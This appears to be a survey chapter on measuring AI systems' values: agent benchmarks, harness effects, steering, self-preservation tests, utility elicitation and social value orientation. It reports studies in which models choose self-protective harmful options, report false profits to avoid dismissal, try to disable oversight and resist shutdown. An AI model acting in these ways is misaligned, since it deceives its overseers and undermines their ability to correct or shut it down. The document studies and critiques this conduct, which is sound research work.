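To create a task, a program draws an environment and two values from one scheme. Gemini 3.1 Pro then writes the request, the starting data and two reference trajectories, or sequences of agent steps. Each trajectory shows how an agent that favours one of the two values might complete the task. The request has to read like a dry work order and may not name either value or hint at a dilemma. Psychologists reviewed all 5,120 candidate tasks, removed 785, and repaired or rewrote another 693.

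In an invented example of the format, a letting agency asks its AI agent to process the week's repair requests. Company policy requires head office to approve any repair above £200, which takes three days. One request is for a £240 boiler repair, and the tenant's record mentions a newborn baby. An agent that favours authority sends the request to head office and waits, while one that favours care books the engineer at once and tells head office afterwards. Both process the request, so task completion alone does not reveal which value the agent put first.

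The design addresses some explanations for an act other than the agent's values, because the request does not tell the agent which value to favour and both outcomes count as success. Every task still includes a request, whereas the Tong test also covers what an agent does unprompted in a simulated home.

### From a trajectory to a score

DeepSeek V3.2 turns the reference trajectories into a rubric, which lists scoring questions for each of the two values. Each question has a weight from 1 to 5 and describes the behaviour that earns 2, 1 or 0 points. Psychologists check the rubrics, and DeepSeek V3.2 then uses them to score everything the agent did. It gives most weight to changes in the records and to what the tools returned, then to the agent's use of the tools, and least to its written reasoning, so an agent that writes about compassion but leaves the boiler broken should earn few points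 for it.

The adherence score for a value in one task is

A = R · Σ<sub>k</sub> w<sub>k</sub> y<sub>k</sub> / (2 Σ<sub>k</sub> w<sub>k</sub>)

where w<sub>k</sub> is the weight of question k, y<sub>k</sub> is the score on it, and R is the top of the reporting scale. The 2 is there because 2 is the most an agent can score on any question. In the boiler example, the rubric for care might have three questions.

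| Question | Weight | What the agent did | Score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did it notice the baby? | 1 | Read the record and flagged the baby | 2 | 2 |
| Did it arrange temporary heating? | 1 | Offered a heater but did not order one | 1 | 1 |
| Did it speed up the repair? | 2 | Marked the request urgent but waited for approval | 1 | 2 |

The last column adds up to 5. The weights add up to 4, so the maximum is 8 and the agent gets 5/8, or 6.25 on a scale of 0 to 10. The agent's adherence to care is the average of such scores over all the tasks that involve care.

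The judge scores the two values separately, so an agent can do well or badly on both. To measure priority, Dong and colleagues compare the two scores within each task. If the agent in the example got 7.5 for authority, authority would beat care in that task. A Bradley-Terry model turns all these results into a ranking.

Lack of skill can still affect the scores. The judge is instructed not to treat a failure or an omission as automatic support for either value, but an agent that fails to use the tools does little that could earn points, so it tends to score low on both. Qwen3 30B A3B had the lowest average adherence on three of the four schemes that Dong and colleagues discuss in detail, and weak tool use could explain this as well as weak values. Comparing two values within a task removes only part of the problem, because an agent with poor tool skills will look obedient if the obedient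 course takes two steps and the caring one takes six.

Dong and colleagues checked several parts of the procedure against human judgement. Six psychologists read 240 reference trajectories without their labels, and the majority matched 95 per cent of them to the right value. On a sample of 100 agent runs, the judge's scores correlated with psychologists' scores at 0.91. Real runs were less clear-cut than the references, and 22 per cent of the 1,200 completed runs leaned towards neither value or came close to a tie.

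### Fourteen similar profiles

Dong and colleagues first ran 14 models in the same harness, ReAct, a simple loop in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools. They found that the models had very similar profiles. The models' average adherence ranged from 5.94 to 6.27 on the five moral foundations and from 5.16 to 6.17 on Schwartz's values.

These averages are poor evidence that the models have similar priorities, because every task puts two values in conflict. Among the 1,200 completed runs, agents that clearly favoured one value covered about 77 per cent of that value's checkpoints and 30 per cent of the other's. Agents that favoured neither covered about half of each. The average is near half in every case, so two models with opposite priorities could have the same average.

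Scores for individual values differ much more. On authority, Grok 4.20 scored 7.80 and Gemini 3 Flash 2.09, but on purity (the sanctity foundation), Grok scored 3.27 and Gemini 8.40. GPT-5.4 Mini scored only 3.49 on care. Another scheme covers 14 life values, such as creativity and health, and the highest and lowest scores for each value were 1.6 to 4.5 points apart.

The rankings are better evidence of a shared profile. Care or loyalty came first in 11 of the 14 models, and authority or purity came last in ten. Conscientiousness was among the top three of six personality dimensions in 12 models, and family loyalty was among the top two life values in ten. Of Schwartz's values, the models on average adhered most to security, self-direction and universalism, and least to hedonism, stimulation and benevolence.

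Benevolence's low rank is surprising because models usually rate it near the top in questionnaires. In a more direct comparison, Dong and colleagues gave four models the same conflicts both as multiple-choice questions and as agent tasks, and report that the resulting profiles clearly diverged. They also offer a theorem to show that agents and language models need not share values, but it establishes only that two ways of testing a model always give the same profile if and only if they always yield the same evidence. Experiments are needed to find out whether the evidence does differ.

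The agreement in the rankings could come from the models, which learn from similar text and are trained in similar ways to be assistants. It could also come from the tasks. One model wrote all 4,335 of them, and if it tended to make the loyal course the easiest or most natural one, every agent would look loyal. Loyalty did have the highest average of the five foundations, at 8.01, with care second at 6.35. Dong and colleagues' instructions for GPT-5.4 describe loyalty as honouring commitments to the user, the team or the organisation. An assistant that merely does what its user asks would show a good deal of loyalty in that sense.

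The judge is a less likely source, since its scores agree well with psychologists' scores. But that agreement shows only that the judge applies the rubrics as people would, and a rubric can be easy to apply even if its task favours one side. The results are also harder to interpret because the model that wrote the tasks and the judge are both among the 14 models tested.

In the VALACT-15K study, people's average choices matched the models' almost perfectly, even though people do not go through a model's training. Facing the same dilemmas can evidently produce similar profiles. To find out how far this explains the agents' results, a tester could have people carry out the same tasks, or run an agent that always takes the shortest route to completion. If that agent also scores 8 on loyalty, the score comes from the tasks. The tester could also rewrite the requests so that the literal reading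 favours the other value.

Differences between models are more informative than similarities. Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3 Flash had the same tasks, harness and judge, so the large gap between them on authority must come from the models themselves, though differences in skill as well as priorities could contribute.

### The same model in four harnesses

Dong and colleagues then moved three of the models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5) from ReAct to three harnesses that people use for real work. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are coding agents, and OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant. For each model and dimension, the researchers calculated the range between the highest and lowest scores across the four harnesses. Of the 93 ranges, 74 per cent were above 1 point and 26 per cent were above 2.

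Some shifts changed a model's priorities considerably. In OpenClaw, conformity rose from seventh to second place among Claude Sonnet 4.6's basic values. Kimi K2.5 scored 3.50 on purity in Claude Code and 7.03 in OpenClaw. The cause is unknown. Each harness has its own instructions and tools. For example, a harness that tells the agent to ask before changing anything might make any model look more conformist.

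Dong and colleagues conclude that changing the harness matters about as much as changing the model. They compare the 93 ranges, each for a single dimension, with the gaps between the models' average scores, which were 0.33 to 1.25 points wide. But averages over many dimensions naturally vary less than scores on single ones. For single life values, the gaps between models were 1.6 to 4.5 points, which suggests that the model still matters more. This comparison isn't exact either, because those gaps cover 14 models and the ranges only four harnesses.

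Chance also contributes to any range. If rerunning a model in the same harness typically moved a score by 0.3 points, four runs would span about 0.6 points on average even with no harness effect. The right baseline for the 74 per cent is therefore the share of ranges above 1 point when a model runs four times in one harness.

A tester can't correct for a harness's effect by subtracting a fixed amount, because the same harness affects different models differently. The table shows three of the dimensions. The first two come from a questionnaire about the need for definite answers, and the third comes from Schwartz's values.

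| Dimension | Change of harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-mindedness | ReAct to Codex | – | 5.96 → 3.29 | 4.18 → 7.67 |
| Preference for predictability | ReAct to OpenClaw | 8.13 → 4.63 | 8.13 → 7.36 | 7.36 → 8.13 |
| Conformity | ReAct to OpenClaw | +2.62 | +1.12 | +0.58 |

GPT-5.4 was more closed-minded than Kimi K2.5 in the ReAct harness but much less closed-minded in Codex. The order of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 on predictability also reversed between the two harnesses. A buyer comparing how closed-minded two models are therefore has to specify the harness.

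It still makes sense to speak of a model's values where its priorities stay stable across harnesses, as they did in about a quarter of cases, where the range was 1 point or less (out of 93 ranges). The other priorities describe a particular model in a particular harness. Four harnesses is also a small sample, so a priority that is stable across all four could still change in a fifth, especially if the fifth is a customer help desk, say, rather than a coding tool.

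### Steering by prompt and by skill

If a harness can shift an agent's priorities by accident, an operator may be able to shift them on purpose. Dong and colleagues gave each of the three models a target ranking of the five moral foundations that was as far as possible from the model's own. GPT-5.4, for example, had to put care first and fairness last. They supplied the ranking as a prompt in ReAct, and in Codex, Claude Code and OpenClaw they installed it as a skill, which is a set of instruction files that an agent can use in its work.

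With the skill, an average of 3.7 of the five values were at exactly their target rank, compared with 1.3 with the prompt. A random ordering would place one value correctly on average, so by this measure the prompt hardly worked. It did partly shift GPT-5.4's ranking, raising care from fifth place to second, but it put no value at its exact target rank. With the skill in Codex, GPT-5.4 reproduced the whole target ranking.

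The skill's average of 3.7 is somewhat inflated because it uses the best of three harnesses for each model, while the prompt was tried only once. The best of three random orderings would place about 1.8 values correctly on average, so the skill did much better than chance. Its advantage over the prompt varied by model. The skill placed all five values correctly for GPT-5.4 and three for Kimi K2.5, compared with none and one for the prompt. The reported averages imply that both methods placed three correctly for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

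It is also unclear whether the skill itself caused the difference. The prompt contained the same text as the skill and its reference files, but it ran in ReAct, while the skill ran in Codex, Claude Code and OpenClaw. Codex might have followed the same ranking just as well from an ordinary prompt. A tester would have to compare the prompt with the skill in each of those three harnesses to separate the skill's effect from the harness's.

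A successfully steered ranking is also weak evidence of what the model would do without the instructions. The skill for GPT-5.4 lists the five values in order and explains which action to choose when any two conflict, so an agent can produce the target ranking just by following directions. This may be enough for an operator. A letting agency that wants its agent to put tenants' safety above company procedure needs that ranking to hold in daily use, and can check this by running the agent, with its skill and harness, on cases like the broken boiler.

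## Own values: what a system prefers for itself

Ordinary requests rarely touch on a system's own interests, so researchers write separate test items for own values. No single item covers them all, because a system might be indifferent to shutdown but object to a change in its goals, or care about neither and still prefer some kinds of work to others. The table lists six parts of own values that a tester can measure separately.

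| Part | What the system would favour | A way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation | Staying in operation | Choices between shutdown and some other cost |
| Integrity of goals | Keeping its present priorities | Choices about futures in which its preferences have changed |
| Autonomy | Acting without monitoring or approval | Agreement with statements, then tasks that offer less oversight |
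| Resources | Money, computing power, influence | Choices between outcomes that give AI systems more or less of these |
| Curiosity | Exploring and learning | What it does when nobody sets a task |
| Task preferences | Some kinds of work over others | Choices between two tasks, one of which it must then do |

### Ends, means and imitation

A system that avoids shutdown may value staying on for its own sake, or it may need to stay on to finish something else. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) traces the second explanation to Steve Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that almost any goal gives a rational system reason to become more efficient, protect the goal from change, acquire resources and stay switched on. For example, a chess program whose only goal is winning can't win while it is off. This argument is called instrumental convergence, because systems with very different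 goals converge on the same means.

Defining a value as a priority that holds across situations helps to tell ends from means. If an agent resists shutdown only while its task is unfinished, continuing to run is a means to finishing the task. Continuing to run may be one of the agent's own values if it also resists shutdown when it has nothing left to do.

Imitation is harder to rule out. A model has probably read many stories about machines that fear shutdown, and it can continue such a story when a prompt resembles one. On the role-play account, the preference then belongs to the character. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) gives this account some support. In one of its experiments, 65.6 per cent of the models' choices went to the candidate or technology associated with whichever model they took themselves to be at the time. The preference followed the assumed identity,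 so a tester can change the result by changing the identity.

### From choices to utilities

Utility elicitation measures many preferences at once. A tester writes a long list of outcomes, makes the model choose between pairs of them, and fits a number, called a utility, to each outcome so that the model chooses outcomes with higher utilities more often. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 500 outcomes and 23 models. The outcomes included a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, AIs gaining the right to own property, and "You receive $500,000."

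They used a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw with mean μ and variance σ². The chance that a model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²))

where Φ, the normal distribution function, turns the gap into a probability. If the means are 1.0 and 0.2 and both variances are 0.5, x wins about 79 per cent of the time. If both variances are 2, it wins about 66 per cent. Unlike the Bradley-Terry model, this allows a model to be more erratic about some outcomes than others.

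A fitted utility is meaningful only if the model's choices are consistent, so Mazeika and colleagues tested for consistency. For the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. A coherent model should also value a 50 per cent chance of $100 at the average of the utilities of $100 and nothing, and more capable models came closer to this. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

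When two outcomes were close, some models always picked "A" or always picked "B". Counting such answers as an even split made the fitted utilities much better at predicting other choices. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models express indifference by sticking to one letter when they have to choose.

Consistency still doesn't show whose preferences the utilities describe. Some of the outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, make sense only for a person. A model could be perfectly consistent by answering as a typical person would, without revealing anything about what it prefers for itself.

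### GPT-4o against a middle-class American

The best-known result comes from Mazeika and colleagues, who had GPT-4o choose between different amounts of wellbeing for different individuals, measured in quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by health). They report that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of some people.

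These comparisons are exchange rates. For each individual X, the researchers fitted a curve to the utility of N units of wellbeing:

U<sub>X</sub>(N) = a<sub>X</sub> ln(N) + b<sub>X</sub>

They then found the amounts at which two curves give the same utility. Suppose one unit for the model has a utility of 1, and the person's curve has a = 0.5 and b = 0. The person then needs e<sup>1/0.5</sup>, or about 7.4, units to match it. If one unit for the model has a utility of only 0.5, the person needs about 2.7. Halving this modest gap in utility cuts the exchange rate by almost two thirds, so a large rate can result from a small difference in how often the model chooses each option. It is also unclear what a quality-adjusted life year would be for a chatbot.

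Mazeika and colleagues measured goal integrity by describing futures in which one of the model's preferences had reversed. Larger models tended to dislike these futures more when the original preference was stronger. The researchers note that this does not show that current models actively resist changes to their values. To measure preferences about resources, they labelled outcomes by how much power each would give an AI. Models of all sizes moderately favoured power gained without coercion, while larger models generally opposed coercive power.

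### Replications and critiques

Newer models have also made consistent choices. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models, and these predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average. But they doubted that the rankings motivate the models.

The models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top third or the bottom third of that model's ranking. Judges who could not see the outcome compared the two pieces of writing.

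| Comparison | How often judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| High-utility outcome against low-utility outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to try hard against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The 95 per cent confidence range for the high-utility outcomes, 48.7 to 53.6, includes chance. The other comparisons show that the models could write better or worse, that the judges could tell the difference, and that a described consequence can affect the quality of the writing. The null result is therefore good evidence that these utilities did not act as incentives. It is only indirect evidence about own values, because the outcomes concerned religions, animals, countries and policies, not the model itself. Writing quality is also just one form of effort. According to *Value Leakage* (2026), how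 long models persisted in an agent task depended on who would receive the resulting donation.

A different critique is that a model's preferences may depend on the setting in which it chooses. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, repeated the elicitation with five models and 50 outcomes, including stopping the model's own shutdown and stopping a change to its values. The models chose either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall order of preferences hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 60.8 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

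The most revealing changes in own values were in how the models ranked outcomes about themselves against outcomes for people. Three of the five models kept the outcomes about themselves in the same order in every context, but across all five models these outcomes moved by an average of 2.7 places among the 50. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other contexts. Depending on which context they used, a tester could have reported that the model puts its own integrity above human life or that it never does.

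Trhlik and colleagues also report that exchange rates differed by a factor of 2.47 for the median pair of outcomes. This is the gap between the highest and lowest of five estimates, which would differ somewhat through noise alone. The typical difference between two contexts was a factor of 1.55. Their exchange rate is also a ratio of two utilities, whereas Mazeika and colleagues compared quantities on a logarithmic curve. The factor of 2.47 is therefore not a valid correction for the GPT-4o figures, which could vary by more or less.

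### Choosing work and then doing it

When a model chooses $500,000 over a kayak, it receives neither, so the choice has no consequence. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) added a consequence by making 20 models do, or at least begin, the task they picked. In one experiment, each model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. At the same length of output, models generally chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones, and this gap was larger in more capable models.

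In a second experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Nearly all of them most preferred "leisure" questions, which the researchers made by letting models write whatever they wanted and then generating questions that would prompt similar text. Requests for recommendations and ethical judgements ranked low for all 20 models. The preference gap typically implied that a model would choose its favourite category over its least favourite 97 per cent of the time. Models also avoided questions whose honest answer the user would not welcome, even though answering them might be useful.

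Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives do not easily explain many of these preferences, since developers often reward models for tedious work. But the preference for leisure has two simpler explanations. The leisure questions were reverse-engineered from what models write freely, so models were already likely to produce the answers. A program also wrote these questions, while Quora users wrote the others, and the same study found that models prefer well-written questions. Quora-style questions written by the same program on other subjects would make a fairer comparison.

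The study also gave models "free time" with web search and other tools, which is closer to a test of curiosity. But exploration in free time may only reflect how an assistant interprets "do whatever you like". Exploration would be better evidence of curiosity if the model had to give up something it otherwise chose.

Choices between tasks also mix own and social values, because a model may pick a task for the user's sake. The design in *Social Priors* (2026) can separate the two. It presents the same task as something a user needs, something a third party will use, something the model does for its own interest, or something nobody will read. It also lets the model opt out. If a model's liking for metaphors disappears when nobody will read them, the model was probably choosing them for the reader.

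Models' reports of what they like only partly match their choices, so neither measure can replace the other. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) discusses a study of AI wellbeing in which self-reports and choices between past experiences had an average correlation of 0.47 across 42 models, meaning that one accounted for about a fifth of the variation in the other.

*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) compared models' verbal reports with their behaviour in a task that involved reading letters. A model sometimes passed up the option that would have made it more productive, often when the letters contained deep reflections or criticism. The researchers also attached coins to the options to see whether models would give up a reward for content they liked. They concede that some models may have been choosing only between high and low numbers of coins, but argue that pure coin-seeking would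 have looked the same in every model and condition, whereas the behaviour varied. However, models could also differ because some understood the payoffs better. The researchers recommend tying costs and rewards to a single behaviour in future studies.

### Choices under threat of shutdown

*Survive at All Costs* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether AI systems prefer to keep operating. Its benchmark contains 1,000 cases in which a system faces shutdown and has two options. The safe option is ethical but may end the system's operation, while the risky one protects the system but harms other people. Each of 20 models wrote two thoughts, one to show users and one to keep hidden, and chose an option in each. The table gives results for five models.

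| Model | Risky choice, shown | Risky choice, hidden | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.9% | 92.7% | 0.0% |
| Grok-4 | 2.7% | 68.2% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.3% | 56.4% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.5% | 2.9% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 25.3% | 1.3% | 0.0% |

Lu and colleagues treat the hidden thought as the one that guides a model's actions. But the prompt requests that thought too, and asking for both a public and a secret version encourages the model to make them differ. In Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, the contrast was reversed. When Grok-4's hidden choice was risky, the reasoning it wrote beforehand leaned towards that choice only 44.3 per cent of the time. Either the reasoning often left out the real motive, or the model invented the secret thought to fit the request.

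The options also limit what the scores mean, because every risky choice combines survival with harm. The test therefore measures whether a model ranks its own survival above ethics. A model with a strong preference for survival but an even stronger one for people's welfare would get the same score as a model with no preference for survival.

In a separate trial, four models kept a company's accounts after being informed that repeated losses would lead to their dismissal. All four reported correctly in two profitable years. By the last of three loss-making years, each reported a false profit in two to four of its five runs. The false reports may reflect a preference for avoiding dismissal or for giving the board good news. Repeating the trial with the same losses but no threat of dismissal would distinguish between these explanations.

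The researchers also identified a pattern of activity inside a model that corresponds to self-preservation. The pattern correlated with risky choices, and adjusting it changed those choices. This suggests that the choices depend on a representation of self-preservation, although a model playing a self-preserving character could use the same representation.

Other experiments that Chin reviews give some support to the idea that models try to keep running as a means to completing their goals. When Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, gave OpenAI's o1 a strongly worded goal, the model tried to disable its oversight in about 5 per cent of tests, compared with less than 1 per cent without the strong wording. Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, found that models resisted shutdown more when they were told that they would never run again. That looks more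 like an interest in continuing for its own sake, although a model that never runs again also can't finish any later task.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, by Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), reviews 19 studies of eight worrying properties and rates self-preservation "weakly plausible". The rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. Three reviewers judged whether each study measured the intended property, covered all of it, and would generalise to ordinary use. No study did well on generalisation. Much of the evidence comes from artificial settings, which may have produced the behaviour. In several shutdown experiments, for instance, researchers deliberately removed the acceptable alternatives.

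Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favours striking results, so it is significant that the rating was still only "weakly plausible". But the models studied date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the rating is weak evidence about newer ones.

### Models trained to have an own value

Nobody knows in advance whether an ordinary model values its continued operation, so it is hard to tell whether a test for this has given the right answer. It is easier to check the test on a model deliberately trained to have this value. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, to treat its continued operation as worth preserving. The training examples show the model responding to talk of shutdown or replacement by pointing to concrete losses, such as unfinished work and what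 it has learned about its users.

The trained model was tested in 36 scenarios. In each, another model talked to it for up to eight turns, and a judge then used a behavioural rubric to rate the transcript from 1 to 10 for self-preserving reasoning or actions. In one conversation, the trained model played a university help-desk assistant during a change of systems. The user repeatedly asked for a short note rather than a pitch, but the model kept recommending that it remain available. The judge gave it an 8 for clear advocacy without refusal or deception.

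A model trained to express the preference being measured can show whether such a test works. If the test can't distinguish it from the untrained version, a low score for any other model means little. The researchers also trained versions with different wording, and the one with the most explicit first-person reasons for continuing scored higher than one that gave ordinary practical reasons. The rubric therefore responds to more than a recommendation to keep the system running.

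However, the training examples contain the same kind of argument that the rubric scores highly. Success here shows that the rubric can detect open advocacy, but it might miss a model that quietly delays its own replacement. A high score in a model without this training could also have a different cause. A useful control would be a model trained to argue just as hard for keeping some other program. If that model also scored high when the topic was its own replacement, the rubric would be measuring a general resistance to change.

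Training can also change how much a model values autonomy and resources. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, trained models on different sets of written principles, including one that describes a virtuous agent with dignity and projects of its own and another that describes an agent subordinate to human authority. They measured both what the models endorsed and how they behaved in agent tasks. With more training, the "virtuous" models increasingly favoured self-improvement, freedom from monitoring and acquiring wealth and power. The "subordinate" models favoured these least but were the easiest to misuse for harmful purposes. Testers can use these models to see whether a measure detects a known difference in preference for autonomy. The behavioural scores are the better check, because a model that agrees with a statement may only be repeating the principles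 it learned.

### Separating an own value from a means

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models value some outcomes as means to others. They wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting points that could lead to a good or a bad end with set probabilities. Suppose the good end is worth 10 and the bad end 0. A model that values the starting points only as means should value one with a 70 per cent chance of the good end at 7, and one with a 20 per cent chance at 2. Larger models came closer to this pattern. The fit was much worse when the probabilities were unrealistic, for example when hard work made promotion less likely.

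The same reasoning applies to continuation, as in the earlier example of an assistant that moves a firm's records to its own replacement. The tester varies how much the assistant's continued operation improves the chance that the records arrive intact, and measures what it gives up to continue. The price must be something that the assistant demonstrably wants in other choices. If D is the improvement in the chance of success, the price P should roughly follow

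P = a + bD

The slope b measures how much a system values continuing as a means to completing the task, and the intercept a measures how much it still values continuing when that makes no difference to the task. The table gives invented figures for two assistants.

| Improvement from continuing (D) | Price paid by the first assistant | Price paid by the second assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 12 | 12 |
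| 0.3 | 6 | 9 |
| 0 | 0 | 6 |

Both systems give up 12 to keep running when the task depends heavily on them, so a single test at that point would not distinguish them. The first has a = 0 and b = 20, and values continuation only as a means. The second has a = 6 and b = 10, and still gives something up to keep running when its replacement would do the job equally well.

Suppose the assistant still gives something up to keep running, even though it understands that the task no longer needs it and it has no other goal that its continuation would serve. That would distinguish an own value from an instrumental one. A general habit of keeping programs running could also produce this behavior, so the tester should check whether the assistant gives up as much to save an unrelated program. She should then repeat the test with different roles and without dramatic talk of shutdown. If the behavior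 persists, and the assistant gives up more for itself than for the other program, that is good evidence that it values its own continuation.

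## Social values: how a system weighs other people and society

A system that will not sacrifice anything to keep itself running may still treat people badly, so social values need separate tests. The term covers both how much weight a system gives to other people's welfare and how far it agrees with a particular society's values. Researchers measure these in quite different ways.

A test that adds a score for concern for people's welfare to a score for agreement with local norms might rate two very different AI assistants the same. Suppose most people in a town expect grown-up children to take in a frail parent, and a daughter asks what to do about her father. One assistant works out at length what would be best for him, for her and for her children, and then recommends a good care home. Another tells her to take him in because that is what families there do, without asking whether he would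 be safe or whether she could cope. The first would score high on welfare and low on agreement, and the second the reverse.

### Dividing coins between self and other

Psychologists measure concern for others' welfare as social value orientation, the weight a person gives to other people's outcomes relative to their own. *Measuring Social Value Orientation* (Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf, 2011) introduced a popular test of it, the slider measure. Respondents answer six questions, each offering nine ways to divide coins between themselves and a stranger. One question might keep the respondent's share at 85 and let the stranger's vary from 15 to 85. The respondent loses nothing by giving the stranger more, so someone who picks 15 probably wants to end up with more than the stranger.

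The answers to all six questions give a single angle:

angle = arctan((mean to other − 50) / (mean to self − 50))

A respondent who takes an average of 85 coins and gives an average of 65 has an angle of arctan(15/35), or about 23 degrees. The table shows the usual bands, with invented examples.

| Orientation | Range of angles | Mean to self, mean to other | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 57.15° to 90° | 60, 95 | 77° |
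| Prosocial | 22.45° to 57.15° | 85, 65 | 23° |
| Individualistic | −12.04° to 22.45° | 95, 55 | 6° |
| Competitive | −45° to −12.04° | 85, 35 | −23° |

The formula subtracts 50 because that is the centre of the payoff range. Without this step, the individualist's 95 and 55 would give an angle of 30 degrees, which falls in the prosocial band.

The labels are much coarser than the angle. The respondent with 85 and 65 is only just prosocial, and giving 64 coins instead of 65 would lower the angle to 21.8 degrees and change the label to individualistic. The prosocial label also covers people who want the largest total for everyone and people who want equal shares, so a tester who needs to distinguish benevolence from fairness has to look at the separate answers.

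### Orientations that researchers assign

Early work used the slider measure to test how well language models could act on an assigned orientation. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Value Alignment Evaluation for Large Language Models*, assigned each of the four orientations to models such as GPT-4. A model first described a person with that orientation, in some runs set itself a matching goal, and then answered the slider questions. Its score depended on how close its angle came to the target. The models leaned towards neutral values over pronounced ones, and Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *ValueDCG*, give "prosocial" as an example of a neutral value. So the models were apparently better at acting fair-minded than ruthless or selfless. They could have had a leaning of their own, or they could have struggled to work out how a ruthless person would divide the coins.

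Researchers still mainly assign the orientations to models as roles. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026), for example, a sample prompt tells a model that it leads a fishing community and has a prosocial angle of 25.10 degrees.

Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, studied models with and without an assigned orientation. They compared eight models with people in the Centipede Game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to pass or end the game. The pot starts at 40 units and grows by 40 each turn, for up to six turns. A player who ends the game takes 75 per cent of the pot and leaves the rest to the other player. The first player gets 30 units by ending the game immediately. By passing, that player could get 90 on the third turn, but gets only 20 if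 the other player ends the game on the second. If the player on the last turn passes, both players get nothing in one version of the game and split the pot equally in another.

Without an assigned orientation, the models played very differently. In the version with the equal split, GPT-5.1 always passed, while GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released less than six months later, took the money from the third turn on. Saponara and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have corrected the older model's tendency to please. Taking early may reflect little concern for the other player, but it may also come from distrust or from misunderstanding the game, since three of the eight models passed a test of the rules less than 23 per cent of the time.

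The researchers then gave the models slider profiles from the people who had played the game. On average, this reduced the distance between the models' choices and people's by 25 per cent in the version that can end with nothing and by 36 per cent in the version with the equal split. Models with higher assigned angles generally passed more often, except on the last turn of the version that can end with nothing, where a pass would hurt both players. Even with these profiles, six of the eight models were further from people's choices in that version than an agent that flips a coin on every turn.

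When the models took the slider test with no assigned orientation, their angles changed with the type of prompt and the order of the options. Saponara and colleagues conclude that a model can choose moves that suit an assigned orientation whether or not it has a stable one of its own. The measure therefore works better for assigning models a role than for finding out how much they care about others.

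### What "self" means for a system that keeps nothing

A model doesn't keep any coins, so it loses nothing by giving a stranger 100. The prompt determines who "self" is. Saponara and colleagues told the model either that it was a participant in an experiment, which made "self" an imagined person, or that it should act as an expert and predict what a participant would choose, which made "self" somebody else. A high angle could mean that the model is playing a generous person under the first prompt and predicting that people will be generous under the second.

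"Self" can also mean whoever the system represents. Zhang and colleagues give the example of lawyers, who need an individualistic orientation in which the "individual" is their client. Suppose an AI agent acting for a small bakery negotiates with a flour supplier over how to divide £100 between the two firms. The money is real, and the bakery loses whatever the agent concedes. An angle computed from many such deals would be informative about social values, but a low angle would indicate loyalty to the user, not selfishness.

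To measure selfishness in the ordinary sense, a tester needs a payoff that the system will give up other things to get. Without one, the angle mostly reflects how the model thinks a certain kind of person would divide coins. Task preferences might work, since the models that Wang, Lobanova and colleagues tested clearly had them. A tester could offer a model a choice between a question of its favourite kind and a dull one that a user badly needs answered, and vary how much the user stands to gain. If the model switches to the dull question only when the user's gain is large, it gives its own preference some weight.

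### National averages and what they hide

Agreement with a society is easier to define because surveys record what its members say they value. A tester gives a model the same questions and compares the answers. The simplest comparison is between the model's average answer and a country's, but an average hides disagreement within the country. The table below gives an invented example in which people say whether an act is never (1), sometimes (2) or always (3) justified.

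| | Never | Sometimes | Always | Mean | Divergence from country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 45% | 10% | 45% | 2.0 | 0 |
| First model | 5% | 90% | 5% | 2.0 | 1.76 |
| Second model | 60% | 10% | 30% | 1.7 | 0.05 |

By the mean, the first model matches the country perfectly, although it nearly always gives an answer that only a tenth of the people accept. The last column uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares whole distributions:

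D = Σ<sub>i</sub> p<sub>i</sub> ln(p<sub>i</sub> / q<sub>i</sub>)

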